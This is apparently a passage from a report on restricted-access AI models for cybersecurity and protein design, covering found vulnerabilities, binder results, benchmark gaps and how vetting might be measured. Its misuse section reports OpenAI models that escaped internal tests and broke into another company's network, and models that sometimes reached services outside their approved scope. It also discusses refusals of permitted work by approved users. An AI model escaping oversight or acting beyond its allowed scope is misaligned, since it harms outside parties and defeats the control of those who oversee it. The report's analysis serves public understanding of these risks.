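OpenAI's best-documented results also come from its own staff. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of those flaws were new. The Vanguard USA reported that the Linux search cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per exploit.

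Reports differ on how many of these flaws OpenAI's work has fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, said that the owners had patched every flaw. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with candidate patches and was still working on others. The second account is more plausible because maintainers have been slow to repair the flaws that Anthropic reported.

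One clear result comes from an outside partner, Dragos, a security company that protects industrial equipment. Dragos tested OpenAI's permissive models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers when they detect a fault.

An independent count suggests that software makers are publishing many more flaws. Epoch AI tracked high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. They reported more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in the highest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks AI almost certainly caused part of the rise, but more people may also have been looking for flaws. The count can't separate the effect of the vetted programs from that of public models, and it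 measures flaws disclosed rather than break-ins prevented.

### Proteins designed in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's results in biology come from designing protein binders, and its *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes them most fully. The company gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 a 30,000-token guide to protein design, internet access and specialised design software that anyone can use. It asked for 30 designs for each target and gave no scientific help after that. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and tested whether they bound to their targets.

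Of 1,320 designs, 354 worked, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results. All 90 designs for one bacterial protein failed. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 35.1% of its designs bound. Anthropic reported nearly 50% for Mythos 5.1 in September, but that test covered 12 targets, so leaving out a few hard ones could account for part of the increase.

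These results are more reliable than most of the companies' other claims because outside laboratories did the measuring. The comparison with normal practice is weaker because Anthropic took its typical success rate of 10–15% from a public database of designs by many teams for many targets. Adaptyv Bio's design competitions allow a closer comparison because the target is the same. For RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs. But Claude could read papers on protein design and use up to 2,500 hours on high-end processors for each target. That much computing would occupy a single processor for more than three months, and many university laboratories couldn't afford it.

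Anthropic said that on three targets Mythos 5.1's designs bound ten times as tightly as the best competition entries. But for one of the three, a Nipah virus protein, it counted only entries aimed at the same part of the protein as the model's designs. An entry aimed at a different part bound about as tightly as the model's best design.

In June Anthropic also said that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Small binders of this kind are not a standard form of medicine. According to Business Standard, it is unclear which diseases Anthropic is working on and how far it has got. Isomorphic Labs, which has worked on drug discovery for years, had postponed its goal of reaching human trials to the end of 2026. Anthropic's vetted biologists began enrolling in August and could not yet have produced a tested drug.

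### How much the fuller version adds

Published scores give some idea of what a user gains by moving from a public model to one with limited access. Each row of the table compares a general or more restricted model with one the developer offers to vetted users.

| Test | More restricted or general model | Model for vetted users | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | Fable 5.2: 74.6% | Mythos 5.2: 75.3% | 0.7 |
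| Programming (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% | 5.1 |
| Protein binders, all targets in one session | Opus 4.8: 22.6% | Mythos Preview: 26.7% | 4.1 |
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | GPT-5.5: 25.1% | GPT-Rosalind: 27.5% | 2.4 |
| Genomics and quantitative biology (GeneBench) | GPT-5.5: 20.4% | GPT-Rosalind: 21.6% | 1.2 |
| Help with laboratory protocols (LabWorkBench) | GPT-5.5: 55.8% | GPT-Rosalind: 63.2% | 7.4 |
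| Finding flaws in websites | GPT-6 Astra: 32% | GPT-6 Cyber: 40.3% | 8.3 |
| Remote exploits (RemoteExploitBench) | GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue: refused every task | GPT-6 Cyber: 95% | 95 |

Fable and Mythos differ only where safeguards interrupt Fable, and most of the scientific research tasks evidently don't involve restricted subjects. A virologist would notice a much larger difference, so an average over all of science doesn't show what the fuller version does for the people it was meant for.

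Protein designers may lose less than virologists when Fable blocks them. They can use an Opus model, and in the August study Opus 4.8 came within about four points of Mythos Preview. With roughly 400 designs from each model, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Opus 4.8 also designed working binders for TNFα, an inflammation signal that the drug Humira blocks, while Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic doesn't know why. How much these scientists gain from Mythos therefore depends on how often the Opus safeguards stop them, which the test scores don't measure.

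GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 are different models, so the differences in their scores reflect skill as well as willingness to answer. OpenAI wrote all three of the tests in the table. Rosalind led by less than three points on two of them, and help with laboratory protocols improved most. Rosalind still failed nearly four out of five genomics tasks, but it used 31% fewer tokens on the genomics test, which would matter to a laboratory that runs long analyses every day. All these scores date from June, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so a laboratory choosing a model in November can't tell from them whether Rosalind is still ahead of OpenAI's best general model.

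The largest gap in security comes from GPT-6 Astra's refusals, and Astra might have completed some of the remote exploits if it had tried. GPT-6 Cyber's lead at finding flaws in websites is better evidence of a difference in skill, provided that Astra attempted those tasks.

None of these scores measures scientific output. A benchmark gives a model a chosen task with a checkable answer, while a scientist also has to decide which question to pursue, wait for cells to grow and repeat failed experiments. In another of Anthropic's August examples, the public model Opus 5 analysed a chemical sample's raw data in about 25 minutes and matched the conclusions of a contract laboratory, whose report had arrived four days after its first measurement. But the laboratory's records showed that one kind of reading took only about two minutes of hands-on processing each time, so much of the delay came from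 waiting between steps. Faster analysis would save those days only if the laboratory also changed how it schedules the work.

### Misuse, accidents and side effects

No case of misuse by an approved user of any of these programs is publicly known. In September, Anthropic reported possible bioweapons-related work but did not say whether any of the accounts had looser safeguards, so it is unclear whether approved users were involved.

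Those reports also met scepticism, according to Business Standard. Anthropic published them within about two weeks of warnings from its own researchers that AI could lead to human extinction, while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position benefits from seeming both powerful and responsible, which is a reason to want outside confirmation but doesn't show that it exaggerated the cases. Some news coverage went further than the evidence. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* said the scientists were using the models "to create potential biological weapons", although Anthropic did not claim to know their intentions.

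The absence of known misuse is weak evidence that vetting works, because few people have had the fuller version for long. If an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 200 organisations, the limit is 1.5%, or three organisations. Using this limit here also assumes that the developer would have noticed any misuse and made it public. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a similar limit for the biology programs, because *n* is not public.

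Models can also cause harm when nobody intends it. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's network in July had escaped from internal tests, The Vanguard USA reported, so no vetted customer was responsible. But a customer who asks a permissive model to attack a test server could face the same problem if the model goes on to attack a real one. When OpenAI tested its models without extra instructions about how they were being deployed, GPT-5.6 Cyber avoided services outside the approved scope 94.49% of the time and GPT-6 Cyber 99.93%, according to ETV Bharat. Those rates equal about one failure in 18 tests and one in 1,400. A security team that runs thousands of sessions could still see a few failures, so it also needs to isolate its test systems.

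The defensive programs have already added to software maintainers' workload. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. They were also sorting through many poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI. Even a correct report about a minor flaw takes an unpaid maintainer's time away from fixing a serious one.

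### Measurements that are missing

The most useful missing figure for applicants is how often approved users are still refused. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published that rate for malware analysts or vaccine laboratories doing permitted work. Both companies could publish the number of blocked requests per thousand for biologists before and after approval, and the total number of suspended accounts, without revealing anyone's prompts.

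No published study compares scientists who got the fuller version with similar scientists who did not. The customers a company names in its announcements are a poor substitute, because the company chooses them and they are often large firms that would have made progress anyway. Tarre quoted a Novo Nordisk executive who was pleased with "the opportunity to explore" GPT-Rosalind, which is more a hope than a result.

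A developer that can't admit every qualified applicant at once could fairly compare laboratories with and without access, with little extra work. Suppose Anthropic approves 200 laboratories but has the staff to enrol only 100 of them in January. It could choose those 100 by lottery and enrol the rest in July. Until then, all 200 would record how long they took to reach agreed milestones, such as a confirmed binder or a stable weakened virus strain, and how many of their attempts failed. A lottery would make the groups similar on average, so a large difference between them in June would probably be due to Mythos. Half the laboratories would wait six months for the model, but the staff shortage would require that even without a lottery.

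An outside body would have to collect the records, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. The group would also be too small to reveal anything about rare misuse. To learn about such misuse, a developer could hire testers to apply under invented identities, as companies already hire people to try to break into their offices. The share of testers who got through, and what they obtained before anyone noticed, would give the first direct estimate of how well vetting keeps attackers out.
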